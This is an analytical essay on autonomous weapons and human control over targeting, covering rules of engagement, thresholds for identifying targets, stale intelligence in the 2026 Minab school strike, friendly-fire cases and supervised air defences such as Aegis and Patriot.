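A cruise missile is a small uncrewed jet that flies to its target and explodes there. The American Tomahawk flies at about 880 km an hour without anyone steering it. It can travel well over 1,000 km, so a long-range flight takes between one and two hours, which is close to the length of the patrol.

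Choosing the weapon's target begins far from the ship that fires it. Under NATO's 2008 doctrine, as Roorda describes it, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, approves broad sets of targets such as military supply or transport. A joint force commander turns the council's political goals into military ones. Staff then study particular sites, check the credibility of the intelligence, and ask whether an attack would be lawful and within the rules of engagement. Next they compare weapons and reject any that would cause excessive civilian harm at that site. The commander assigns a weapon to the target, and the unit that will fire it goes through similar steps in more detail, considering factors such as the time of day, the direction of attack and the daily habits of civilians nearby.

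Once a target is approved, planners give the missile a chain of waypoints that avoids high ground and known air defences. In flight, the land-attack Tomahawk fixes its position by satellite navigation, by comparing the height of the ground below with stored terrain data, and by matching the view of the ground to stored pictures. These methods locate the missile but cannot confirm that the target is still what planners approved, such as a building still in use as a barracks.

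The ship or submarine crew load the mission and fire on an order from higher command. They do not choose the target and normally cannot check it independently, so launch authority helps prevent unauthorised firing but does little to prevent an attack on a bad target.

Versions of the Tomahawk in service since 2004 also have a satellite link. A controller can redirect the missile to another target, or have it circle while he waits for information. Roorda places the point of no return for such a weapon at the moment reprogramming is no longer feasible, which may be well after launch. If no message arrives, however, the missile attacks the target in its memory. People therefore decide to attack before launch, and the link only lets them revise that decision.

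Before that point, according to Roorda, the person who decides needs to know five things: the present situation, how the weapon will function, how the situation might change before impact, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the orders and the law require. A well-staffed headquarters can establish all five for a runway or a bridge. Predicting how the situation might change is much harder when the target can fly away.

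### Weapons that search for a target

NATO doctrine distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, planners already know enough about a particular object, such as a vehicle at a known location, to schedule an attack on it. In dynamic targeting, they have approved a set of targets, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, but must collect more information about each one they find and get an authority's approval before attacking it.

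A Tomahawk strike on a fixed site is deliberate targeting. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, works from an approved set of targets, but nobody approves the individual target later. Its crew load the search area and a library of hostile radar signals, and the Harpy compares the signals it receives with that library for two hours or more. The crew choose the class of target and the area without selecting an individual radar or needing to know whether one is there.

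Roorda gives an example with the same structure, in which a platform searches an area for enemy tanks and releases a munition only after the software has recognised one. He still puts the point of no return at the launch of the platform, because nobody can influence the outcome after that.

This division of labour suits the Harpy because an air-defence radar transmits a distinctive signal, and very few civilian objects transmit anything similar. But the signal doesn't show who is nearby. An enemy can park a mobile radar beside a hospital, so whoever draws the search area has to judge the likely civilian harm at every place in it where a radar might be, rather than at a single location as with a cruise missile.

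Later designs have often restored an operator's control during flight. The Harop, from the same manufacturer, adds a camera and a radio link through which an operator can choose the target and call off the dive. The camera also lets the weapon attack targets that emit no signal, which are much harder to recognise automatically.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 24 types of loitering munition. They concluded that autonomous features had made it less certain how operators control particular targeting decisions, and they were also concerned about the use of these weapons in populated areas. Their catalogue relies on public material, which is better evidence of what a weapon can do than of what an operator did in a given strike. Manufacturers commonly promise that a person can approve or stop the attack, but outsiders cannot easily tell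 whether that person had the time and information to do either.

As with the Harpy, people would set an autonomous fighter patrol's targets, area and time before take-off, and the aircraft would then search for them. The search would be harder than the Harpy's because enemy fighters may keep their radars off, and they share the sky with airliners.

### Can rules of engagement become code?

Rob Trsek, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had led formations of F-15 fighters, thought the patrol was feasible. In *Cutting the Cord*, a research paper for the Air War College, Trsek (2014) argued that software could follow rules of engagement if commanders first made the rules objective.

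Trsek starts with the fact that fighter pilots already shoot at aircraft more than 20 or 30 miles away, long before they can see them, when electronic evidence identifies them as hostile under the rules of engagement. This evidence includes heading, altitude, speed, rate of closure, point of origin, transponder codes, and the type and mode of the other aircraft's radar. Software can read all of it, and Trsek expects software to apply a rule more consistently than a tired or frightened pilot.

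A commander would then set the level of confidence required to fire on a target, and could vary it by type of target. Below that level, the aircraft does not fire, even if the mission fails as a result. Trsek concludes that a person is still responsible, but that responsibility moves up to whoever chose the variables and thresholds.

Trsek also calls the extension from a cruise missile to an autonomous aircraft "a much smaller step than imagined". He is discussing air interdiction, meaning attacks on ground targets behind the front, where planners have already designated fixed targets. He is right about target choice for those missions, because an aircraft that bombs an approved depot does much the same as a Tomahawk, after the same work by planners. He says this role is more restricted than the one he proposes for air combat.

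Moving to a patrol is a larger step, because the commander approves a class of targets instead of a specific object, and software makes the approval decision that NATO's dynamic targeting assigns to a person. The Harpy is the closer precedent for this, but it looks for a much simpler kind of target.

Trsek's method works better for some rules than for others. Software can apply limits on area, time and number of weapons directly, because they are already numbers. A hostile act can often be coded too, at least in the plain case where another aircraft fires a missile at the jet. Hostile intent, meaning evidence that someone is about to attack, is much harder to code. Trsek accepts that a machine cannot "feel threatened" and that commanders would have to express intent in measurable terms. He considers this readily achievable for air combat.

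The measurements he lists describe movement and emissions, and the same readings can have several causes. A fighter that approaches quickly with its radar on may be attacking, or it may be coming to look at an unknown aircraft, as air forces routinely do in peacetime. A radio warning ten minutes earlier or a diplomatic quarrel the week before may distinguish the two. Programmers can add some of that context as variables, but only if they think of it in advance, and an opponent who works out the formula can stay just outside its thresholds until ready to attack.

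Trsek gives the example of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. He thinks an autonomous system would also have counted the airliner's heading, range and closing speed as signs of a threat. But it might, in his view, have given proper weight to the airliner's steady climb and lack of a targeting radar, and ambiguous identification would have kept it from firing. This is plausible if the commander had set a high threshold. With a low one, the measurable facts could have been enough for the system to classify the airliner as hostile.

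A state could also leave hostile intent out of the code. Pilots need the rule mainly because they may have to shoot first to survive. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an uncrewed system has no such need and could hold its fire until someone shoots at it. In open war, a government can also declare an enemy's air force hostile, after which a pilot needs to establish only that an aircraft belongs to that force. If the order covers only declared enemies and aircraft that have already fired, the uncrewed aircraft does not have to judge intent. The state would lose some jets this way, and the order is of little use in a crisis, before anyone has been declared hostile or opened fire.

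The rule on surrender is also hard to code, because pilots in flight have no generally accepted way to signal it. Planners would have to create a signal and tell the enemy what it is.

The word "objective" is also a problem. Schmitt and Thurnher would have commanders preset limits much as Trsek would, but they call the choice of each number subjective. They compare these limits to rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law requires, and they expect commanders to set strict limits when no person is in the loop. On this view, the software applies the limits objectively, but someone still has to justify them.

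### Advance control directives

A busy headquarters may not have time to choose those numbers well. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes that commanders use an advance control directive to decide beforehand what an autonomous system may do when nobody can supervise it. Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where a patient can sign an advance care directive to say which treatments doctors may give once the patient can no longer decide.

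Devitt addresses systems too fast for a person to follow, systems so slow that attention drifts, and swarms too large to watch. In each case the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, slowing fast systems down and speeding slow ones up to suit human thought. During the mission the software would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the response the commander had authorised for the matching scenario, and provide a record when contact resumed.

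Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the document. Three overlap with the mission authorisation: a description of the system, the terrain and weather conditions in which the permission holds, and the authorised missions with their limits. The other six are the legal framework, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, lines of responsibility, safety procedures, arrangements for recovering damaged aircraft, and the records to keep. The lines of responsibility would fill a gap by separating behaviour that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised. This would address some of the problems that arise when civilian engineers write the software of a military aircraft.

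The two documents would probably work best together. A directive that took weeks of simulation to prepare could cover an aircraft type, a software version and a kind of mission. The commander could then write the day's order within its limits in an hour.

Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and no conversation covers every way it might develop. She responds that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that commanders can limit it to the functions they are able to plan for.

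The second half of that answer is stronger than the first. A doctor or relative who sees that a directive no longer fits the patient can question it, but software that never departs from its instructions will follow them even in situations they were not written for. Consent also differs, because a patient accepts risks to his own body, while a commander accepts them for people on an airliner who know nothing about it. Devitt does point out that a commander faces legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. Her proposal has also not been tested, so nobody yet knows whether officers would use such a document to think or merely to tick boxes, a danger she recognises.

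### Counting encounters

One calculation that belongs in any such document is the number of protected aircraft, such as airliners and medical flights, that the jet is likely to meet. Suppose that planners have traffic records showing 0.02 encounters per 1,000 square km per hour. (The rate is invented for illustration.) The expected number is the rate multiplied by the area and the time:

expected encounters = rate × area × time

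In its box of 5,000 square km, the patrol can expect 0.1 encounters with airliners an hour, or 0.2 in two hours and 1.0 in ten. If encounters happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent in two hours and 63 per cent in ten. A commander who extends the patrol to ten hours should therefore plan on meeting an airliner.

Shrinking the area to 1,000 square km could keep the longer patrol at 0.2 encounters. But a fighter flying at 900 km an hour would cross a square of that size, about 32 km on each side, in roughly two minutes, so it might have almost nothing to do there.

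An encounter with a protected aircraft is harmless if the software recognises it and does not fire. Trsek defines risk as the probability of failing to tell targets apart, multiplied by the consequence. This formula covers a single decision, so the risk for a whole patrol also depends on the number of encounters. If the software would wrongly attack one in every 1,000 protected aircraft it met, the expected number of wrong attacks on the two-hour patrol would be 0.0002, or one per 5,000 flights. That risk may look acceptable to a commander who signs one order.

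A government has to assess this risk across the whole fleet. If 500 jets each flew one such patrol every day, they would attack a protected aircraft about once every ten days on average. The two-missile limit restricts the damage any one jet can do but doesn't change that average much, because almost all the wrong attacks would be the first on their flight. Only a smaller area, a shorter time, emptier airspace or better identification would reduce the average substantially.

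The rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Airliners follow routes and timetables, so a box with a low daily average may be crowded between one and two in the afternoon. The rate can also change after the planners have looked it up. If a neighbouring country closes its airspace and airlines reroute across the box, traffic might rise fivefold, and the two-hour patrol would carry the risk the commander had calculated for ten hours.

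### How an authorisation goes stale

Even Schmitt and Thurnher treat time as a critical issue. The more time has passed since a person last set the parameters, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use the weapon. In their example, planners study the daily pattern of civilian life in a target area, but the pattern then changes and the weapon attacks on the basis of the old one.

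The facts an order relies on go out of date at different rates. For the patrol from 13:00 to 15:00, the list of enemy fighter types may stay correct for months, while the airline timetable is good for perhaps a day. The positions of friendly aircraft are out of date within minutes, and a ceasefire can cancel the whole order at any moment. A single end time does not show these differences. The commander would do better to identify the fact the order depends on most, estimate how long it is likely to stay true, and either set the end time to match or require the aircraft to receive fresh data before it fires.

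He also has to count from when the staff drew their traffic picture, not from when the patrol begins. If they drew it at 06:00 and the jet arrives at 13:00, the picture is already seven hours old at the start of the patrol.

Old data can lead to civilian deaths even when a weapon behaves predictably, as the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

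The school had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Within two weeks of the strike, two sources told Reuters that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*.

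In July, CNN's sources added that the targeting system had carried warnings about old records, and that senior commanders had approved some strikes anyway to save time. An analyst had noticed the change at the site, but the note stayed in a separate tool and never reached the database behind the strike list. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, also relays CNN's report that staff had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites for later. That order is sensible if buildings keep their purpose, but much of the data in this case was more than ten years old.

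All these accounts of the cause rely on unnamed officials, though reports from several outlets agree on the central point, the old intelligence. By September the Pentagon had not released its investigation and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, so the details may change. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff, overreliance on AI tools and a compressed schedule in which American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

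If these accounts are right, the Tomahawks flew for at most a couple of hours on information that was years old, and people had given every approval in the chain. None of the accounts describes a missile that went astray. A short flight therefore gives little protection against outdated information if the order doesn't limit how old the data behind it can be.

A warning that commanders can dismiss is also a weak limit. For an autonomous aircraft, a state could have the mission-loading software reject any target or traffic data older than a set age, unless a named officer signs for the exception. The software would record the signature so that an investigator would know whom to ask. Like the others, this rule would limit military operations. A force with 1,000 targets to strike in a day and too few analysts to check them all would have to attack fewer targets or start later.

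## Identifying a target well enough to attack it

The school at Minab had stood in the same place for years, so analysts could have checked it before anyone launched a missile. A fighter patrol first encounters its targets in the air, often more than 30 km away, and may have only a minute or two to identify each one. On a fully autonomous aircraft, the software would have to do this alone. The third of the seven tests is whether the aircraft will hold its fire unless the evidence reaches a threshold that the commander approved. To apply this test, a state has to know how much weight to give each kind of evidence and how high to set the threshold.

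### What each clue can prove

Beyond visual range, pilots rely on electronic clues. Rule 40 of HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009) lists most of the main ones among the factors relevant to verifying a target in flight.

| Clue | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted friend-or-foe reply | A valid reply is strong evidence of a friendly aircraft | A missing reply does not prove an enemy |
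| Civil transponder code | The aircraft presents itself as civilian | That it is civilian, since a military aircraft can send the same code |
| Radar or engine signature | Often the type of aircraft or engine | Which country is flying it |
| Radar emissions | The model of radar, and whether it is searching or tracking | Anything at all, if the other aircraft keeps its radar off |
| Point of origin | That the aircraft took off from an enemy airfield | That it is military, if airliners use the same airfield |
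| Height, speed and course | That it is too fast to be an airliner | That a slower aircraft is harmless, or a fast one hostile |
| Reports from other sensors | Facts that the jet's own sensors missed | That the report is still correct and refers to this contact |

In identification friend or foe (IFF), the fighter sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the other aircraft replies automatically. Older military modes reply with an unencrypted number that anyone can copy. Mode 4 and its successor, Mode 5, encrypt the exchange with keys that change regularly, so a valid reply almost certainly comes from a friendly aircraft.

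Despite its name, an identification friend or foe (IFF) system can only confirm friends. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Airliners never give an encrypted reply because they have no military keys, so a rule that treated the lack of one as hostile would make every airliner in the area a target.

Radar can help identify an aircraft's type. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine leave a pattern in the radar echo that depends on their number and speed. The radar needs a view into the engine, so the method works best when the other aircraft is flying roughly towards it. Even a perfect reading identifies only the engine, which doesn't establish who owns the aircraft. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a converted Boeing 737 with the same engines as the airliner, and Kuwait and the United States both fly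 the F/A-18.

Several of these methods require the jet to transmit. Under radio silence it cannot interrogate a transponder, use its own radar, or radio a warning to the other crew and listen for a reply, which is also on the manual's list. It can use only infrared cameras, receivers that pick up other aircraft's radars, and whatever its own side sends it. Radio silence therefore makes the jet worse at identifying targets while its commander cannot see or stop it.

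Before they fire, pilots normally need to find no sign that an aircraft is friendly and some positive sign that it is an enemy. Software should have to make these two findings separately. If it merged all the clues into one score, a fast approach on a threatening course could make up for the lack of any evidence about whose aircraft it was.

Some missiles already recognise aircraft automatically. The seeker on the AIM-9X Sidewinder, a short-range American missile, forms an infrared image instead of just following the hottest point. Trsek, citing the defence publisher Jane's, writes that the seeker compares this image with a stored library and can identify the type of aircraft. In a normal shot, though, the pilot has already chosen the target, and recognition mainly helps the missile stay on that aircraft if it releases flares. On a fully autonomous jet, similar software would have to choose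 the target. Even a correct identification would give only the aircraft's type, which is not enough when both sides, or a neutral neighbour, fly it.

### Doubt, and software as good as a crew

The law sets no percentage for the required certainty. Under the manual, attackers should verify an aircraft in flight by the best means available, allowing for how immediate the threat is. If they doubt whether a normally civilian object is serving a military purpose, they may attack it only if the information reasonably available to the commander gives reasonable grounds to believe that it is.

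Airliners have stronger protection. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that an airliner is not contributing to military action, and it does not lose its protection merely by entering a no-fly zone. Even if it has lost that protection through its own conduct, nobody may attack it while they could still divert it or control it in another way, and an "appropriate level of command" ought to decide whether to attack. A jet acting alone cannot refer that decision to a commander, so the simplest way to comply is to program it never to fire at an airliner.

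The rule on doubt fits an unidentified contact less well, because it covers objects "ordinarily dedicated to civilian purposes" and nobody yet knows whether the contact is one. The duty to verify still applies, however, and a commander whose aircraft cannot tell a bomber from an airliner has not met it.

The manual's authority is a little weaker in air-to-air combat than it appears. Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, explain that the 1977 Protocol's rules on precautions apply as treaty law to air attacks on land targets. For combat between aircraft, every state must rely on customary law. They say the manual, which Sassòli helped write, considerably clarifies the law in this field but also contains "some innovations". A government could therefore accept the duty to verify and still dispute some of the manual's details.

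The manual's commentary deals directly with autonomous aircraft. According to the passages that Pattyn (2025) quotes in *The Manual on International Law applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, programmers may let the aircraft engage potential targets only on reliable information that the targets are lawful. Its sensors and software must perform comparably to a crewed or remotely piloted aircraft. The rule on doubt is the same for autonomous, remotely piloted and crewed aircraft.

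"Comparable" is a useful standard because engineers can test it. They could give pilots and software the same recorded encounters and count the mistakes of each. But a fair comparison has to give each only the information it would have on a real mission. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft has a live link, a supervisor and perhaps a telephone line to air traffic control, while an autonomous jet out of contact has only its own sensors and an ageing traffic picture. Software that matches a pilot in the laboratory could therefore easily do worse on a mission over the sea.

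The kinds of mistake matter as well as the number. An aircraft may be unacceptable if it occasionally fires at a type of airliner that no pilot would misidentify, even if its software misidentifies fewer fighters than pilots do and has a lower average error rate.

### The same sensor over two seas

Suppose that a classifier, the software that labels contacts, flags 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others. (The figures are invented.) These rates describe the classifier, but the commander needs to know how likely it is that a flagged contact is really hostile. That also depends on *h*, the share of all contacts that are hostile:

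chance that a flagged contact is hostile = 0.95*h* ÷ (0.95*h* + 0.01(1 − *h*))

The result for 1,000 contacts differs greatly between a sea with mostly civil and friendly traffic and one where half the aircraft are hostile:

| | 5% of contacts hostile | 50% of contacts hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft | 50 | 500 |
| Hostile aircraft flagged | 47.5 | 475 |
| Other aircraft | 950 | 500 |
| Other aircraft flagged | 9.5 | 5 |
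| Chance that a flagged contact is hostile | 83% | 99% |

If the commander sets the threshold at 95 per cent, the same jet may fire on a flag over the second sea but not over the first. To reach 95 per cent over the first sea, engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from one in 100 to about one in 380.

They could instead require a second clue, such as an engine signature as well as an image. If both clues had the same error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would wrongly flag only one non-hostile aircraft in 10,000. The chance that a flagged contact was hostile would rise above 99 per cent, even over the first sea. But the jet would miss almost 10 per cent of hostile aircraft instead of 5.

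A daylight camera and an infrared camera that look at the same misleading shape are likely to make the same mistake, so the second camera adds much less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. An encrypted reply or a filed flight plan is a more useful second check because it does not depend on what the aircraft looks like.

The least certain number is *h*, because nobody can count the hostile aircraft beforehand. Half of a patrol's contacts may be hostile during a raid, and almost none an hour later, after the raiders have left. The commander's safest choice is the lowest share he considers plausible.

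The problem remains even when the software reports a confidence figure. Engineers commonly train a classifier on a fixed mix of examples, and its confidence figures reflect that mix. If half of the training examples were hostile, the classifier might report a 99 per cent probability that a flagged contact over the first sea is hostile, when the true probability is 83 per cent.

The earlier estimate for the two-hour patrol assumed that the software would wrongly attack one in 1,000 protected aircraft. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 100 as a target meets that assumption only if other checks, such as the rule on civil transponder signals, prevent nine in ten of the resulting attacks.

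### Who sets the threshold

The threshold for firing depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If shooting down a non-hostile aircraft is *C* times as bad as letting an enemy go, firing makes sense only when the chance that the contact is hostile exceeds *C* ÷ (*C* + 1). A threshold of 95 per cent implies that a wrong shot is 19 times as bad as a missed enemy, and 99 per cent implies 99 times. A commander who accepted 83 per cent would be treating a wrong shot as only about five times as bad.

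Few officers would want to defend that last figure after the loss of an airliner. A single ratio is also too crude, because the wrong target might be a friendly fighter with two people aboard or an airliner with 300. This weighing cannot replace the rule on doubt either, so a commander who badly wants to stop a raid still needs reasonable grounds for each attack.

The government should set, in the rules of engagement, the minimum confidence in a target's identity required before an aircraft may attack. The mission commander should be free to raise this threshold but not to lower it. Engineers should measure the error rates, but they have no authority to decide how many enemy bombers a country should let through to avoid shooting down an airliner. If nobody sets the threshold explicitly, the manufacturer's default will apply.

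Trsek goes further and argues that people should always control the number, type and weight of the variables as well as the threshold. This suits software with written rules much better than a trained neural network. With written rules, a programmer can give an aircraft's point of origin twice the weight of its speed. In a neural network, training sets the weights, and even the engineers may be unable to explain them. A commander using such a network would mainly control the final threshold and any separate rules that forbid a shot.

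A strict threshold for identification can also lead to deaths, because an enemy bomber that the jet fails to identify may go on to sink a ship. Instead of firing or leaving, the jet can often fly closer and look. An uncrewed jet can do this without endangering a pilot, so its commander has less excuse for a long-range shot at a doubtful contact.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

In April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s flew closer to two American Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq but still misidentified them and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Trsek summarises the official investigation.

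The errors began before take-off. The procedures for including helicopters in the daily flying plan were unclear, and the mission crew commander on the AWACS, the radar aircraft that was supposed to direct traffic, was not currently qualified. His crew knew the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the F-15 pilots. The crew also used non-standard terms for the position and height of the radar contacts and never labelled them friendly or hostile.

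The pilots then had to identify the helicopters themselves. The Black Hawks' transponders were sending the wrong code in Mode 1, an unencrypted military mode. The encrypted Mode 4 gave one correct friendly reply, but after that both fighters' attempts failed for reasons investigators could not establish. The pilots flew past to look, and the lead pilot took the helicopters for Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq used, because a Black Hawk with external fuel tanks resembles a Hind with weapons pods. Before firing, neither pilot contacted the airborne command element, the senior authority in the air, although the rules of engagement required it.

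An autonomous aircraft would also have had no label from the AWACS and would have received the same wrong Mode 1 code. Its cameras would have recorded the same misleading shape created by the fuel tanks. Trsek thinks better optics and an image library would have helped, and they might have if the library had included Black Hawks with external tanks.

Trsek's argument about the omitted call is stronger. He thinks it virtually certain that software would not have skipped a required step. He is right if programmers include the step and the link works. An aircraft out of contact could not make the call, so it would have to hold its fire unless its designers removed the safeguard that the pilots ignored.

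The single Mode 4 reply was probably the best chance to save the helicopters. Trsek thinks it would have made most pilots hesitate. Software that used only the latest reply would have ignored it, as the F-15 pilots in effect did. But programmers could easily write a rule that forbids attacking a contact for ten minutes after one valid encrypted reply, regardless of later replies or images. Unlike better recognition, this rule needs no new technology. Its main drawback is that an enemy who captured a working transponder could use it as protection until the keys changed.

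### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In the most recent large case, which is still unexplained, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced an apparent friendly fire incident the same day and said the cause was under investigation. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences shot the fighters down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

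The official statement did not specify whether the fire came from the ground or the air. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, and the command declined to comment. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 shot down all three F-15Es. TWZ could not confirm this but thought the damage to one of them was consistent with an attack from the air.

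Investigators have not publicly explained the misidentification. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) found in late September that public information still did not fully explain it. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the three losses to friendly fire without giving a cause. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es' transponders were on.

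A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he found the case "perplexing". Pilots normally interrogate the other aircraft's transponder and, if they get no friendly reply, fly closer to look at it. In his view, silent transponders would not have justified an attack without a sign of hostile intent, and an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. He inferred from the crews' survival that heat-seeking missiles with small warheads had probably hit their aircraft from behind. If so, the attacker may have been close enough to identify them by sight.

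An expectation of hostile aircraft may have contributed. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. Fox News' *3 US warplanes shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* (2026) reports a Kuwaiti army statement that its air defences had confronted "hostile aerial targets" at dawn. A pilot who believes that most aircraft around him are hostile will accept weaker evidence that any one of them is, as the calculation allows. That belief can be badly wrong when an ally is flying many fighters through the same airspace.

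An autonomous jet could have made the same mistake without being frightened, if planners had loaded too high an estimate of the share of contacts that were hostile. If the report that only one F/A-18 was involved is right, a single mistaken belief led to the loss of three aircraft within a short time. A software fault could cause more losses, because every jet running the same version would have it.

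Both incidents also suggest that "comparable to a crewed aircraft" is a modest standard. Trained crews have shot down their own side's aircraft in daylight, in one case after flying past for a visual check. A state could hold its software to a higher standard than the average crew meets, particularly where airliners are flying.

### Decoys and unfamiliar conditions

The error rates in the example hold only while the contacts and conditions resemble those in the tests. A change in light, weather or viewing angle can alter the rates. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other aircraft instead of 1, a flagged contact over the first sea would have a 50 per cent chance of being hostile, down from 83. The commander would have no warning of this unless somebody was checking flagged contacts against their true identities.

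In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. It did well with images taken at a slanting angle by one sensor. With images taken from almost directly overhead by another sensor, it was right perhaps a quarter of the time, but its reported confidence was still about 90 per cent. A threshold on reported confidence would have let most of those errors through.

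Recognition software has improved considerably since then, and aircraft against an open sky are easier to pick out than missiles on the ground. But air forces publish almost nothing about how their air-to-air software performs outside its test conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the weakness remains. Even trained people can misidentify a familiar aircraft after a small change to its appearance, as the Black Hawks' fuel tanks showed.

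An enemy can use decoys to create the same problem deliberately. The American MALD, a small jet-powered decoy, imitates the radar signature and flight path of a larger aircraft so that defenders will track it and waste missiles on it. Suppose the enemy adds 50 such decoys to the 1,000 contacts over the first sea, and the classifier flags them as readily as real fighters. The chance that a flagged contact is a real hostile aircraft then falls from 83 to about 45 per cent.

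Most of these extra errors would not harm civilians, because a decoy is enemy military equipment and a lawful target. But they could soon use up the missiles of a jet that carries two. After a few patrols wasted on decoys, the commander might demand a closer look before each shot, which would also protect airliners. Or he might relax the threshold to let the jets engage more contacts, which would endanger airliners.

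An enemy can also try to deceive the target-recognition software. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle with a patterned surface that a widely used image classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. They had full access to the classifier, which an enemy air force normally would not have. But air forces build uncrewed aircraft partly because they can accept losing them. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that the United States has lost at least 45 Reapers in operations against Iran. An enemy may recover the software from any aircraft that comes down in its territory. Unless the software reliably erased itself, the state would have to assume that the enemy could study it and look for markings or manoeuvres that deceive it.

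## Supervising automatic fire: Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

Since the 1980s, some warships and missile batteries have carried weapons that can detect a target, choose it and fire without anyone approving the shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several American examples, including Phalanx, a gun that protects ships at very short range; Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers; and Patriot, the Army's long-range air-defence missile system. Their crews supervise them by setting the conditions for firing, watching what happens and stopping the weapon if something looks wrong. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior reviews, which makes it more important that supervision works.

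### From SAGE to Aegis

Air defence became automatic because attackers arrived faster than people could plot them. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces the change to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later threat of atomic air attack. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) began directing the air defence of the continental United States in the late 1950s. It combined reports from radars around the edge of the country into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range. The operators then ordered an attack. Later, SAGE could send updates to the interceptors with no person in between.

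The Navy started work on a smaller version for its task forces in 1956. When Aegis and Patriot entered service in the 1980s, computers could handle the whole sequence from detection to launch.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls learning from an engineer at the main contractor that the firing logic for Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No airliners fly at that height, and a government fighting a nuclear war would accept almost any risk. Patriot, by contrast, works much lower, among civil and friendly aircraft.

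Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His early studies supported the view that its rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, because they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the guidance changed after the war and that by 2002 it made automatic engagement the default.

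### What the crew sets and what the machine does

Kahn and colleagues compare the modes of Aegis and Patriot and find that they do much the same things. Phalanx is simpler.

| System and mode | What the crew sets beforehand | What the machine then does | How the crew stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Auto SM | Rules for identifying a threat | Picks out threats and alerts the crew | By not ordering the shot |
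| Aegis, Auto-Special | The same, plus conditions for firing | Fires at anything that meets the conditions | By halting the engagement |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Rules for identifying a threat | Picks out threats and ranks them | By not ordering the shot |
| Patriot, automatic | The same, plus conditions for firing | Fires at anything that meets the conditions | By halting the engagement or aborting the missile in flight |
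| Phalanx, automatic | The sector and limits on speed and course | Searches, tracks and fires its gun | By ordering it to hold fire or leaving automatic mode |

The Auto SM and semi-automatic modes need an order to fire, so a distracted operator who fails to give one endangers the ship or battery. In the automatic modes, which fire without an order, a distracted operator may not stop the system from firing on a passing aircraft.

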